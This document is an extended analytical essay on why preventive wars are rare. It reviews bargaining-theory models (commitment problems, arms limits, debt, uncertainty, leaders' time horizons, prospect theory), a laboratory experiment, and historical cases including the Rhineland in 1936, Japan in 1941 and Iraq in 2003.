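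The agreement still depends on the weapons staying scrapped, so it works best for weapons that take years to replace. Chadefaux gives the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which held back the American navy when it was about to overtake Britain's. The treaty led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. But Japan, which had also signed, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

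States have bargained over other sources of power too. Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire in 1769 alarmed Austria, and in the partition of 1772 Austria received territory taken from Poland to offset Russia's gains. In 1951 France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority, partly so that neither could secretly prepare for another war.

Chadefaux also explains why such bargains can fail:

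- Some weapons can't be divided. A state can't build half of its first nuclear bomb, so it may have to choose between giving up too little to satisfy its rival and giving up so much that it becomes the one in danger.
- A state that disarms to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against its other neighbours. Russia could hardly have cancelled its army reforms before 1914 for Germany's sake without weakening itself against Austria-Hungary.
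- Voters, generals or a new leader may reject the bargain. A gunman shot the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, in 1930 after he signed a naval agreement that many on the right saw as treason.

Economic growth is harder still to bargain over, because it makes a country richer as well as stronger. China is unlikely to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. In Chadefaux's model, such growth can lead to war if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. A patient rising state can make a large concession today because its future growth will make up for it, but an impatient one refuses. He suggests that a rising democracy and a declining autocracy might be the most dangerous pair, though he admits nobody can observe a government's patience directly.

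A rising state may also hold back from arming without any negotiation. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's own decision to arm. Economic growth could in principle also cause such shifts, but Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare".

If a rival can see a weapons program and would attack before it is finished, a state has little reason to start one. In the example, a state that arms openly is attacked and gets 2.4, but it gets 4.4 if it leaves the balance of power alone. It therefore doesn't arm, and the declining state never has to carry out its threat. This would explain why preventive wars are rare even if declining states are willing to fight them.

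### Hidden programs and uncertain forecasts

The threat of attack doesn't work as well against a secret program. Suppose the rising state arms without its rival noticing. The declining state expects no change and accepts 56% of the flow in the first period, then finds it is weaker and has to settle for 48%. The rising state's total goes up from 4.4 to 5.12, minus whatever the program cost.

The declining state knows its rival has this temptation. Debs and Monteiro find that it may attack on suspicion, because always waiting for proof would encourage secret programs. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, adds that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that aren't arming at all. This makes sense if governments need less evidence to attack when they expect an easy victory. Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of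 Iraq in 2003 as their example.

In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Bas and Schub (2017) find that uncertainty about the future balance of power makes peace more likely, whereas Debs and Monteiro find that uncertainty about a rival's weapons can cause war. Earlier models assume that states know how power will shift. In Bas and Schub's model, states estimate the shift from both sides' past and present capabilities.

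This matters most after a sudden change. Suppose that, in the example, a stroke of luck has just raised the declining state's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7. If the state knows that the gain will disappear next period, it attacks now. But if it thinks there is an even chance that the gain will last, its expected chance of winning next period is 0.65, and waiting is again worth up to 5.68. It attacks only if it is more than about 61% sure that the gain will disappear.

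Bas and Schub conclude that earlier models predict too many wars and that a sudden window of opportunity is less dangerous than it looks. They report that tests on power shifts and wars between states support their model. Commitment problems still cause some wars in the model.

In the example, uncertainty prevents war because it makes the expected decline smaller, but it could also make it larger. A state that is sure its chance of winning will fall to 0.65 stays at peace, but one that thinks 0.65 and 0.50 are equally likely attacks. Uncertainty therefore makes preventive war rarer only if leaders don't tend to imagine the worst.

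### Larger payments and smaller prizes

The rising state in the example can hand over only what it has now, but it will have plenty later, so it could solve this problem by borrowing. *War with Sovereign Debt*, an earlier version of Krainin, Ramsay and Wang's *Preventive war and sovereign debt*, describes the rising state as short of cash but not bankrupt. It sells bonds to outside investors, gives the money to the declining state, and repays the investors from its larger share once it is stronger. In the example it needs to borrow only 0.28. At 11% interest it would owe 0.31 in the next period, when its share of the flow will be 0.52.

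In Krainin and colleagues' model, investors can trust the rising state to repay them even though its rival can't trust it to keep a promise. Krainin and colleagues assume that the rising state repays if it can, because defaulting would cut it off from credit it needs for other purposes. They also assume that the lender is outside the conflict. If the declining state itself lent the money, the rising state would have as much reason to default as to break any other promise.

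Borrowing prevents some wars but not all. The interest may be so high that the rising state prefers to fight, or investors may doubt that it could repay. Their doubts are most justified when the shift in power is large but unlikely, because the rising state can't repay if the shift never happens. Krainin and colleagues therefore expect a nuclear program to cause war more often than a purchase of conventional weapons that would shift power by the same amount on average.

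Their model also predicts that war is more likely when credit is expensive. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* tests this on pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992 and finds evidence that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. Expensive credit also makes a war harder to pay for, which by itself should make war less likely. However, the causation could run the other way, since investors may demand higher interest when they see a war coming.

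The test also doesn't show that anyone has used loans to buy off a declining rival. Germany in the 1920s may be the closest case, since it depended on American loans to pay reparations, but it paid them because it had lost a war, not to reassure France. Krainin and colleagues note that American lending to Europe fell from $598 million in 1928 to $142 million in 1929, and suggest that expensive credit in the Depression increased the danger of war.

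A rising state could also make victory less valuable. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) models a rising state that can keep a trade barrier, which lowers the value of the market the two states are dividing. If war breaks out while the barrier is in place, the barrier becomes permanent. Suppose a barrier in the example cuts the flow by a tenth. Fighting now is worth 5.04 to the declining state, while waiting is worth up to 5.22 because the rising state will remove the barrier once the shift in power is over. Both states lose a little trade but avoid war.

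Liu and Wen mainly use "war" to mean a trade war. They argue that trade barriers helped keep economic relations between the United States and China calm until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Trade and Chinese power then grew quickly, and the United States started a trade war in 2018. But Liu and Wen also mention that China had been useful against the Soviet Union and that power had been shifting more slowly, so it is hard to know how much the barriers mattered. Their argument is less convincing for a military war, because a conqueror could remove the barrier.

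Liu and Wen also cite a 2021 model by Schram in which the declining state uses low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise. If that is common, full-scale preventive wars could be rare even though declining states often use some force.

### Slow shifts can cause wars too

All of these changes make the model predict less war in at least some cases. But Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, finds that the model may predict more wars than earlier work suggested. He lets the shift in power continue for any number of periods and shows that even a fairly slow shift can cause a war if it lasts long enough.

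An example with more patient states shows how. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, so the whole flow is worth 100 and a war leaves 80. Suppose also that the declining state makes the offers, which is the version of the model more favourable to peace. If its chance of winning is now 0.70, a single fall causes a war only if it takes that chance below 0.44, so a single fall of four percentage points would not cause one. But suppose the chance falls by four points in every period for ten periods, until it reaches 0.30.

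At that point the rising state could win 56 by force, so it would leave the declining state at most 44, which is worth about 40 today. Handing over the entire flow until then would add less than 10. The declining state can expect 56 from fighting now, so it attacks. The slower decline in the first section, from 0.70 to 0.60 over ten periods, remained peaceful because it was much smaller and the states were less patient.

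Krainin also finds that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. A declining state might accept concessions for years and then attack when they are no longer enough. Counts such as MacDonald and Parent's could miss such a war. The delay makes the theory harder to disprove, because its defenders can say the war hasn't happened yet.

If Krainin is right, the rarity of preventive war is harder to explain. Britain's decline relative to the United States was gradual, but it was also large and lasted for decades, so a model that allows for long shifts could have predicted a war. The slow pace of the decline may therefore not be enough to explain why the two countries stayed at peace.

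### Do these models explain rarity or just fit it?

Someone who can choose freely among these models can explain almost any outcome. They can say that a power shift stayed peaceful because the rising state limited its weapons or was afraid to build them, or that war broke out because the program was secret or credit was too expensive. They can also use uncertainty to explain either result.

In response to Reiter's count of preemptive wars, Chadefaux argues that such wars may be rare because states negotiate over power before the situation becomes dangerous. He could be right, but preemptive wars would also be rare if leaders seldom wanted to fight them. His explanation therefore needs evidence that these negotiations happened, in addition to the absence of wars.

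Fortunately, the explanations should leave different evidence behind:

| Why the shift remained peaceful | Evidence we would expect |
|---|---|
| The states bargained over power | Arms limits or transfers of territory before the shift was complete |
| The rising state was afraid to arm | Weapons plans that its leaders dropped because they expected an attack |
| The declining state was unsure about the trend | Official forecasts that disagreed or kept changing |
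| The rising state borrowed money | Foreign loans followed by large payments to the rival |
| The rising state kept the prize small | Barriers that it removed once it was stronger |

If researchers looked at a full list of peaceful shifts and usually found none of this, the reason for restraint would probably lie outside these models.

Researchers could test the argument about fear of attack more directly by looking at cases where a declining state suddenly becomes unable to attack for reasons unrelated to its rival, such as another war. If fear had been holding the rival back, the rival should then start to arm openly. Its arms program shouldn't change much if the declining state was never going to attack anyway. Researchers would have to decide which states were able to attack before looking at which states armed, or they could again fit the theory to the results.

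The cases already mentioned are mixed. Chadefaux writes that France's foreign minister Choiseul kept the French navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's in the eighteenth century to avoid provoking a preventive attack. But Germany built its fleet before 1914 despite Fisher's leaked threats. China's nuclear program in the 1960s is especially hard for Debs and Monteiro to explain. The United States knew about the program and considered attacking, yet China went ahead and the United States did nothing to stop it. They could answer that an attack would have been too costly. That is plausible, but it would mean that the expected cost of war did more to keep the peace than the visibility of the program.

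### When a low rate hides a high risk

If fear of attack does stop many states from arming, the historical rate of preventive war is a poor guide to the risk for a state that arms anyway. Suppose that 100 states could each arm fast enough to alarm a rival. If they did, the chance of attack would be 5% for 60 of them and 60% for the other 40. The governments know which group they are in, so all 60 low-risk states arm, but only 2 of the 40 high-risk states do.

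On average, about four wars will occur. A historian who studies these cases will find 62 power shifts, about 7% of which end in preventive war. If all 100 states had armed, 27% of the shifts would have ended in war. And if one of the 38 states that held back decided to arm, it would face a 60% chance of attack, more than eight times the rate in the historian's data.

Chadefaux makes a similar point about negotiations over power. States adjust their arms programs and conquests to what they think others will tolerate. As a result, many shifts in power never happen and don't appear in the historical record.

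Nobody knows how large this effect is in reality. Many governments decide against a weapons program because it is too expensive, and their records may not mention fear of attack. The correction doesn't apply equally to every rising state. One that arms because a powerful ally protects it, or because its rival is too weak to attack, is more like the first 60 states, so the 7% figure may be about right for it. The effect should also be weaker for shifts caused by economic growth, because few governments would keep their countries poor to avoid alarming a rival.

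## What is missed by treating states as single rational actors?

The bargaining models treat each state as one person with stable aims and sound judgment. Governments consist of politicians, generals and parties who want different things and may leave office long before a power shift is complete. This could make preventive war more likely than the models predict in some cases and less likely in others.

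### Can rational governments disagree?

Fearon assumes that two rational governments will disagree about who would probably win a war only if one knows something the other doesn't. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner rejected this in 2000, arguing that rational people who know the same facts can still disagree about how a war would go. For example, two competent general staffs might read the same reports and each expect to win. Kirshner (2023), in *Classical Realism in World Politics. Précis to a Symposium*, calls Fearon's approach "hyper-rationalist".

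If Kirshner is right, some wars would happen even if both sides shared everything they knew. But when both sides would lose a lot by fighting, a disagreement about who would win has to be large to cause a war. In Fearon's $100 game, where each player loses $20 by fighting, both prefer some split to war unless their estimates of one player's chance of winning differ by more than 40 percentage points. Kirshner's objection therefore matters most when governments expect to lose little by fighting. Krasner's (2024) reply to Kirshner defends the explanatory value of power by asking whether Mexico or Canada is likely to attack the United States, whoever leads them.

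Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts most of Fearon's reasoning but argues that it makes individual wars unpredictable. Two governments can adjust their offers to reflect whatever they know about each other's strength and resolve, so these known factors shouldn't cause a war. War breaks out when a government happens to demand more than its rival will tolerate. If the government knew beforehand that its demand was too high, it would ask for less. Gartzke expects researchers to get fairly good at predicting crises, but to do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars.

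Gartzke's original proof put the chance of war in such a crisis at 50%. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) corrected this, because a government that knows its demand might start a war will ask for less. If one player in the $100 game would lose $20 by fighting, and thinks the other's loss is equally likely to be any amount up to $50, the chance of war is 30%. If the first player would lose $40 instead, the chance falls to 10%. A forecaster could therefore know that costly wars are rarer without knowing which crisis will lead to one.

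A commitment problem can cause war even when nobody is uncertain, but Gartzke thinks such wars must be rare, though without counting them. If a settlement could solve the commitment problem and end the war, both sides would prefer to reach it without fighting. If no settlement could, they would have to fight until one was physically unable to continue, and most states would avoid such a destructive war. In the first section's worked example, a war that destroyed 80% of the flow instead of 20% would be worth starting only if the declining state's chance of winning were going to fall from 0.7 to below 0.22.

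### The defence of the rational approach

In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) thinks bargaining theory correctly treats war as the result of two sides responding to each other, but does not adequately explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Lake calls for a new behavioral theory of war. Debs and Monteiro answer that a strictly rationalist model can account for the invasion.

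In a 2013 reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Lake praised their model but argued that a rational model that predicts a war may not be the right explanation for it. For example, a model with only two players leaves out that Saddam Hussein was also trying to deter Iran and a possible rebellion at home, which gave him a reason to leave everyone unsure about his weapons.

In a broader defence, Lake and Wan (2025) argue in *Paradigm Shift* that a war can be bad for a state but good for the people who decide to fight it, so those people's incentives can explain many apparently irrational wars. This approach still assumes that actors are rational, but it no longer treats the state as a single actor. It also makes the theory easier to fit to any outcome, unless researchers decide beforehand whose incentives count.

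### Leaders pay for war and successors pay for decline

Levy points out that a leader who starts a war now faces its political consequences, but can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor. The American strategist Bernard Brodie thought that gambling everything now for a speculative gain in the distant future was "most uncharacteristic of politicians". Levy suggests that elections shorten leaders' time horizons further. He also cites strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after a defeat.

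In the worked example, the declining state attacks because its chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.6. Suppose its leader cares about the future only while he is in office. If he has more than about a 6% chance of losing office in each period, he will prefer to wait. The rising state can satisfy him with what it has today, because he may be out of office before its offers shrink.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports that a 2011 experiment by the political scientist Dustin Tingley found more preventive wars when players had more reason to care about future rounds.

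Leaders' short time horizons explain restraint better when the decline takes decades. If a rival will finish a nuclear weapon next year, the current leader will probably have to deal with it. The rising state's leaders may also be short-sighted, and unwilling to make a large concession now so that their successors can benefit from the country's later strength.

### Who pays for the war?

Fearon sets aside leaders who gain from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Such leaders should be more willing to fight, but in the worked example this makes little difference. A leader who feels only half of the destruction attacks if the chance of winning will fall below 0.65, instead of 0.64. The difference in interests between leaders and citizens matters more if war gives a leader or faction something that a settlement with the rival can't.

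Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 may be an example. *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) argues that domestic causes mattered as much as external ones. Mass immigration had caused a severe economic crisis, and between 1953 and 1956 a "war coalition" formed among Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion, the bosses of his party, Mapai, and the army. Each had different interests but expected a war to serve them. No concession from Egypt could easily have satisfied all three.

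Divisions within a government can also prevent war, as they did when civilian leaders rejected their generals' calls for war before 1914. So the effect of factions depends on whether those who want war can act without the others' consent or persuade them.

### Do democracies start preventive wars?

Schweller found no preventive war started by a democracy. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, he argues that declining democracies instead accommodate the challenger, form defensive alliances or build up their own strength, depending on whether the challenger is a democracy. He limits this argument to strong opponents because he thinks voters and democratic institutions do much less to prevent attacks on weak ones.

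Some leaders have talked as Schweller would expect. President Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators", and in 1950 he dismissed the head of the Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, for publicly favouring one. The British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that he would certainly have lost the election if he had campaigned for rearmament against Germany. If voters would not accept rearmament, they were even less likely to accept an attack.

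But voters may stop opposing preventive war when they consider a specific threat. The Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* reports a poll taken before the Iraq war in which Americans preferred deterrence to preventive war by 66% to 25%. When pollsters described particular threats, support rose dramatically.

The 1956 war is the harder case for Schweller, because Israel was a democracy. Israel attacked on October 29, and the British and French air forces joined two days later (Golani 2010, *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*). Egypt was much larger than Israel, so it's hard to dismiss as a weak opponent. Levy and Gochal made this war their test case in *Democracy and Preventive War* (2001). Schweller's best defence is Levy's point that the war also had other causes. If the war was preventive, its short length also counts against Gartzke's expectation of a fight to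 the finish.

The invasion of Iraq contradicts the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars, but not the narrower claim that they never fight them against strong opponents. Just before the invasion, the Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003) described it as potentially the first preventive war fought by a democracy. That would be wrong if the 1956 attack on Egypt counts as a preventive war.

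Even the evidence for Levy's milder hypothesis, that democracies are only more reluctant to start preventive wars, depends on how a few cases are classified. Suppose there have been ten preventive wars, and that a third of the states that could have started one were democracies. If democracies were no more reluctant than other states, there would be about a 2% chance that they started none of the ten, a 10% chance that they started at most one, and a 30% chance that they started at most two. Counting both Israel and the United States as having started one would therefore remove most of the evidence that democracies are more reluctant.

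### Gambling to avoid a loss

Levy cites experiments in which people gamble to avoid a loss but prefer a sure gain to a gamble. This pattern fits prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A leader who sees his country's present position as normal may view decline as a certain loss and war as a chance to avoid it. Levy adds that people seem to discount future gains more than future losses, which gives a distant decline more weight. He concludes that preventive war may appeal to leaders more than Brodie suggested, and considers Japan's 1941 attack on the United States a good example.

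If leaders think this way, it is more puzzling that preventive wars are so rare. But the theory doesn't always predict war, because defeat is also a loss, and usually a much larger one than decline. It also doesn't specify what leaders will regard as normal. If they get used to each small decline before the next one comes, they may never feel that they face a large loss.

Leaders in the same position may also choose differently. In *Why leaders choose war*, Renshon (2006) finds that individual leaders' beliefs matter. His five cases are the Suez crisis, Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor, American debates about preventive war after 1945, the nuclear standoff between India and Pakistan, and the invasion of Iraq. Usefully, he includes cases in which leaders considered preventive war and held back. But Levy warns that beliefs and attitudes to risk are hard to measure even in one case, so historians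 may infer them from the decision they are trying to explain.

Differences between leaders can't easily explain restraint over a long decline. Suppose only one leader in five would be willing to start a preventive war. If five leaders hold office during the decline, the chance that at least one would be willing is 67%.

### Preventive war in the laboratory

Abbink and colleagues tested the bargaining model with 470 students in Nanjing. In each round, two players divided 10 tokens and then another 10. Both times, the rising player proposed a division and the declining player could accept it or fight. Fighting cost each player 5 tokens, and the winner took all 20, whatever they had agreed before.

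In the basic version, the declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage and a 30% chance in the second. Fighting at once was worth 0.8 × 20 − 5, or 11 tokens. The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason to be generous in the second, so the theory predicts that the declining player will always fight immediately.

The other versions each changed one feature:

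| Version | Value of fighting at once | Predicted rate of preventive war | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11 | 100% | 56.6% |
| First-stage chance of winning is 70% | 9 | 0% | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promises are binding | 11 | 0% | 44.3% |
| Players can exchange messages first | 11 | 100% | 28.9% |
| Same two players for all 20 rounds | 11 | 100% | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | 7 | 0% | 26.8% |
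| Fighting costs 1 token each | 15 | 100% | 71.8% |

Smaller power shifts, binding promises and more expensive fighting each reduced the number of wars, as the theory predicts. But the players' choices were much less consistent than it implies. They often kept the peace when fighting was the rational choice, and often fought when a peaceful deal was available.

In the basic version of the experiment, 47% of declining players still fought after being offered all 10 tokens. Abbink and colleagues suggest that many of the others accepted because they disliked risk or because 10 out of 20 seemed fair. Concern for fairness could also lead players to fight. When fighting cost 9 tokens, an offer of 7 should have been enough to prevent it, but many declining players rejected anything below 10. Only 8% fought when offered 10.

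Binding promises didn't end the fighting, partly because rising players promised too little in 42% of cases. Messages helped more than binding promises, although in theory they should have no effect. They seem to have helped players agree on an equal split, either 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each.

The experiment supports the basic logic of the commitment problem, but it can't show how often real states will fight. The researchers chose numbers close to the point where war becomes worthwhile, and participants earned only about $10 on average. Each player was also one person, with no generals, voters or successors to consider. The experiment also isn't a good test of prospect theory, since players probably saw the tokens on offer as gains.

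### Which omissions could explain why preventive war is rare?

Leaders' short time horizons seem to be the best candidate for what the single-actor model misses, especially when decline is slow. If so, we would expect rulers who think they will stay in power for life to start more preventive wars. The evidence from Germany is mixed. Kaiser Wilhelm II had ruled for 26 years when Germany went to war in 1914, but his government had also passed up earlier opportunities.

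Democracy can explain only some of the restraint. In *Strategies of prevention*, Walker (2008) examined how Britain, Russia and the United States dealt with rising rivals over long periods since 1816, and found that declining states tended to prefer non-military responses. Russia was an autocracy or a communist dictatorship for nearly all of that time. Walker attributes these states' choices partly to domestic political constraints and rulers' beliefs, which can restrain an autocrat too.

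Prospect theory and leaders' ability to shift the burdens of war onto others both make it harder to explain why preventive war is rare. If either strongly affects real decisions, the restraints on declining states must be stronger than the simple bargaining model suggests.

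## How well do leaders judge power trends?

In the bargaining model, both governments know how the odds of winning a war will change. Real leaders have to forecast this, and a bad forecast could lead them to start a needless war or to wait too long.

Leaders may not have one agreed forecast to work from. In *The Weary Titan* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg studied how British officials judged their country's relative power between 1895 and 1905. No office had the job of judging it as a whole. The Admiralty counted battleships, the Treasury worried about what the country could afford, and the War Office tried to estimate how many soldiers Russia's new railways could carry towards India. The politician Joseph Chamberlain pointed to weak exports as proof of economic decline, and his opponents answered with trade figures that looked healthier. The navy was supposed to match the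 next two largest fleets combined, but by 1901 its political head was leaving the American fleet out of the comparison.

If most governments work like this, the "expected shift" in the model corresponds to several estimates that nobody has combined. This might make preventive war rarer, because leaders have no obvious moment to act when decline is slow and there is no agreed measure of it.

### Britain and France in 1936

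On March 7, 1936, Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, a region on its western border that it had agreed to keep free of soldiers. The U.S. Naval Institute (1955) puts the force at about 35,000 men, with only three battalions west of the Rhine. The French estimated it at 265,000, according to the U.S. Army Heritage and Education Center's *Rhineland Occupation*. French troops could have stopped the operation quickly, according to German History in Documents and Images, but the French government overestimated the German force and did not want to act without Britain. The French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, called for "urgent, brutal, decisive measures", but Britain refused to support them.

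Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent a war forever, contrary to the usual criticism that they misjudged Hitler. These leaders thought the balance of power had already moved in Germany's favour by 1936, but that British rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade. This forecast gave Britain a reason to delay war and implied that Germany had the preventive motive. Hitler did tell his commanders in November 1937 that Germany's advantage would shrink after about 1943–45.

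The political scientist Scott Silverstone thinks British leaders were much less sure what Hitler would do. In the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), he says the documents show a fear that attacking would guarantee another great war. According to Levy, Silverstone also finds that British and French leaders worried that a preventive war would divide the public at home and that even victory would leave an unstable order that few people accepted as legitimate. Levy thinks this argument is important but needs more testing.

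The idea that Britain was buying time explains why it made concessions while rearming. It explains Britain's refusal to support France only if British leaders overestimated the German army, because otherwise 1936 was a better time to fight than 1939. Silverstone's account doesn't depend on that mistake. It also fits his observation, in New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016), that no prominent figure in Britain called for a preventive war in March 1936, not even Winston Churchill, who later called the Second World War "The Unnecessary War".

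The two accounts imply different answers about whether better information would have changed Britain's choice:

| If British leaders had known that... | Ripsman and Levy's account | Silverstone's account |
|---|---|---|
| the German force was small and the army still weak | They would have had less reason to wait | They would still have feared the consequences of attacking |
| Hitler would start a great war anyway | Little would change, because they already expected one | They would have had a much stronger reason to attack |

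Both accounts could be partly right, since a cabinet contains people with different expectations. The chapter *British Decision Makers' Perceptions of Nazi Germany's Intentions* finds that leaders such as Anthony Eden and Neville Chamberlain attended to evidence selectively, giving most weight to information that was vivid or that seemed credible to them personally. Germany's military capabilities had only a weak influence on what they thought Hitler intended, so an accurate count of German battalions might have done little to change their view of him.

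Britain's forecast was partly right. By 1940 Britain had the fighters and radar it had lacked in 1936. But Germany had also grown stronger, partly by taking over Austria and Czechoslovakia, and it defeated France in six weeks.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders forecast the balance of power well and still chose a disastrous war. In late 1941 their navy had 70% of the American navy's tonnage. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, reports that they expected this to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944, excluding battle losses. He considers the projection correct. It was fairly easy to make, because Congress had passed a law in July 1940 to expand the navy by 70%, and warships take years to build. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, it had ten aircraft carriers in the Pacific to America's three, and it would never again be so strong relative to the United States.

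Japanese leaders also knew that they would probably lose a long war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack, had warned the prime minister that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year" but had no confidence in a second or third year. In a paper for a conference with the Emperor in September 1941, the military admitted that the war's end was very hard to predict. It hoped that Japanese victories in Southeast Asia or a British surrender would turn American opinion against the war.

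Japan's serious mistake was underestimating America's willingness to fight. Many Japanese officers thought Americans were too comfortable and divided to bear heavy losses. Japan planned to seize and fortify the islands of the western Pacific so that the United States would decide that retaking them was not worth the casualties. American officials misjudged Japan too. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, correctly expected an attack to end in disaster for Japan. But he thought "no rational Japanese" could expect any other result, and so he wrongly considered an attack unlikely.

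Better information about American industry would hardly have changed Japan's choice. The essay *Planning for War* describes elite army officers who studied the strength of Japan's enemies, learned how weak Japan was by comparison, and ignored their findings. Better information about American resolve might have mattered more, but Japan's leaders would still have weighed it against how bad peace looked. In July 1941, after Japan occupied southern Indochina, the United States imposed an embargo that cut off 80% of Japan's oil. The United States wanted Japan to leave Indochina and China before trade resumed. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, said that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, so it had to fight.

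Through the embargo, the United States helped cause Japan's decline. In Monteiro and Debs's theory of economic causes of war, which they illustrate with the Second World War, a stronger state may try to limit a weaker one's growth, and the weaker one may prefer to fight. American officials meant to stop Japanese expansion without a war, but the embargo gave Japan a reason to attack before its oil ran out.

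Scholars disagree about whether Japan's decision to go to war with the United States was rational. Record cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who finds that Japan's leaders debated long and agonized over two terrible options, and who thinks their choice met the usual standard of rationality. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, thinks the decision makes sense only if one stops assuming that Japan decided rationally, and explains it through prospect theory and the army's desires and emotions. Sagan's view is hard to accept in full because, according to Record's evidence, the army had never properly evaluated the United States as an enemy, and the leaders avoided discussing at their conferences what defeat would mean.

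Japan's leaders concluded that seizing British and Dutch colonies would almost certainly bring the United States into the war, so they attacked American forces first. Record thinks they failed to appreciate how hard it would have been for President Roosevelt to persuade Congress to declare war over European colonies. A more accurate estimate of that difficulty could have changed their plan even if their values had stayed the same. They might have taken the oil of the Dutch East Indies and left Pearl Harbor alone, at least for a while.

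### Iraq in 2003

The American government's estimate of Iraq's weapons was wrong about the present as well as the future. In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies jointly concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They expected Iraq to have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it, though the State Department's intelligence office dissented on the nuclear program. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no significant chemical or biological stockpiles.

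The analysts had some reason for suspicion. Iraqi scientists reported in 1987 that they were ready to move towards a weapon and expected a first bomb in the mid-1990s, according to a passage from Silverstone's book quoted in The American Conservative. Western intelligence did not discover much of that program until after the 1991 Gulf War. Because they had underestimated Iraq once, analysts were quick to interpret ambiguous evidence, such as purchases of aluminium tubes, as signs of another hidden program.

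Better information was available before the invasion of Iraq. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002, and in March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. President George W. Bush said in 2004 that he would still have invaded if he had known beforehand what he knew by then. The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, so a government determined to act could still have made a preventive argument.

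But a correct estimate in 2002 would have made the war much harder to sell. According to Levy, American leaders used popular fear of an Iraqi nuclear weapon as a main justification. Without that fear, Congress and the British government might have refused to go along. This can't be tested, but the false estimate probably mattered more to the coalition for war than to Bush himself.

### The Soviet economy that never caught up

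American forecasters also exaggerated Soviet growth, and no war followed. In 1958 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, warned that if Soviet industrial output kept growing by 8 or 9% a year, it would come dangerously close to the American level by 1970. The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the leading American textbook, suggested that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one between 1984 and 1997. Soviet growth slowed, and even by the CIA's later estimates, Soviet output never reached 60% of the American level.

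According to the theory, an American leader who believed these forecasts had some motive for preventive war. But the Soviet Union was not predicted to overtake the United States for decades, and the prediction depended on growth rates that could change. The United States could also respond by arming, investing in science and trying to grow faster. Nuclear weapons also made war far less attractive, so we can't conclude from this case that slow or uncertain trends are enough to prevent war. A more accurate forecast would not have changed the decision to wait, though it might have calmed the argument over defence spending.

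Forecasts of Soviet military power caused more alarm. NSC 68, an American strategy paper from April 1950, predicted that within four years the Soviet Union would have enough atomic bombs and bombers for a decisive attack. As New America's article recounts, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews and some military officers, academics and commentators called for preventive war while there was still time. The forecast of about 200 Soviet bombs by 1954 was fairly close, as later estimates put the number at about 150. But few Soviet bombers could reach the United States, which by then had more than ten times as many bombs. Truman and Eisenhower both decided against an attack.

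### Deadlines and secrets

Preventive war seems to gain supporters when a forecast includes a date. The elder Helmuth von Moltke argued for attacking France in 1875. Silverstone (2016), in *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox*, writes that Moltke expected France to be ready for a war of revenge by 1877 and thought that 100,000 more Germans would die if Germany waited. The French army was in fact being reorganized, which Moltke expected to add 144,000 soldiers. But France did not attack in 1877, and the two countries stayed at peace until 1914.

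Moltke wanted to attack Russia in the winter of 1887–88, again before the odds got worse. Bismarck did not dispute the army's calculations, and he too feared French and Russian hostility, but he refused because of what he thought would follow a German victory. A correct reading of the trend, which both men shared, therefore did not settle whether to attack.

A deadline matters because doubt favours waiting only if a government can learn more before it is too late to act. In the first section's worked example, suppose the declining state has a 70% chance of winning now and thinks this is equally likely to stay at 70% or fall to 50% next period. The average is 60%, as in the original example, so the state attacks. Now suppose its chance falls only to 69% next period, and it then learns whether a later fall to 50% is coming. The state waits, because waiting is worth up to 5.97, compared with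 5.6 for fighting now. It can still fight at 69% if it learns that the fall is coming, and half the time it will learn that it doesn't need to fight.

British leaders in 1936 thought they had years to learn more and rearm, while Japanese leaders had shrinking oil stocks. Leaders can also be wrong about a deadline. Moltke based his on the assumption that France and Russia would attack once they were ready, but counting battalions could not establish that they would.

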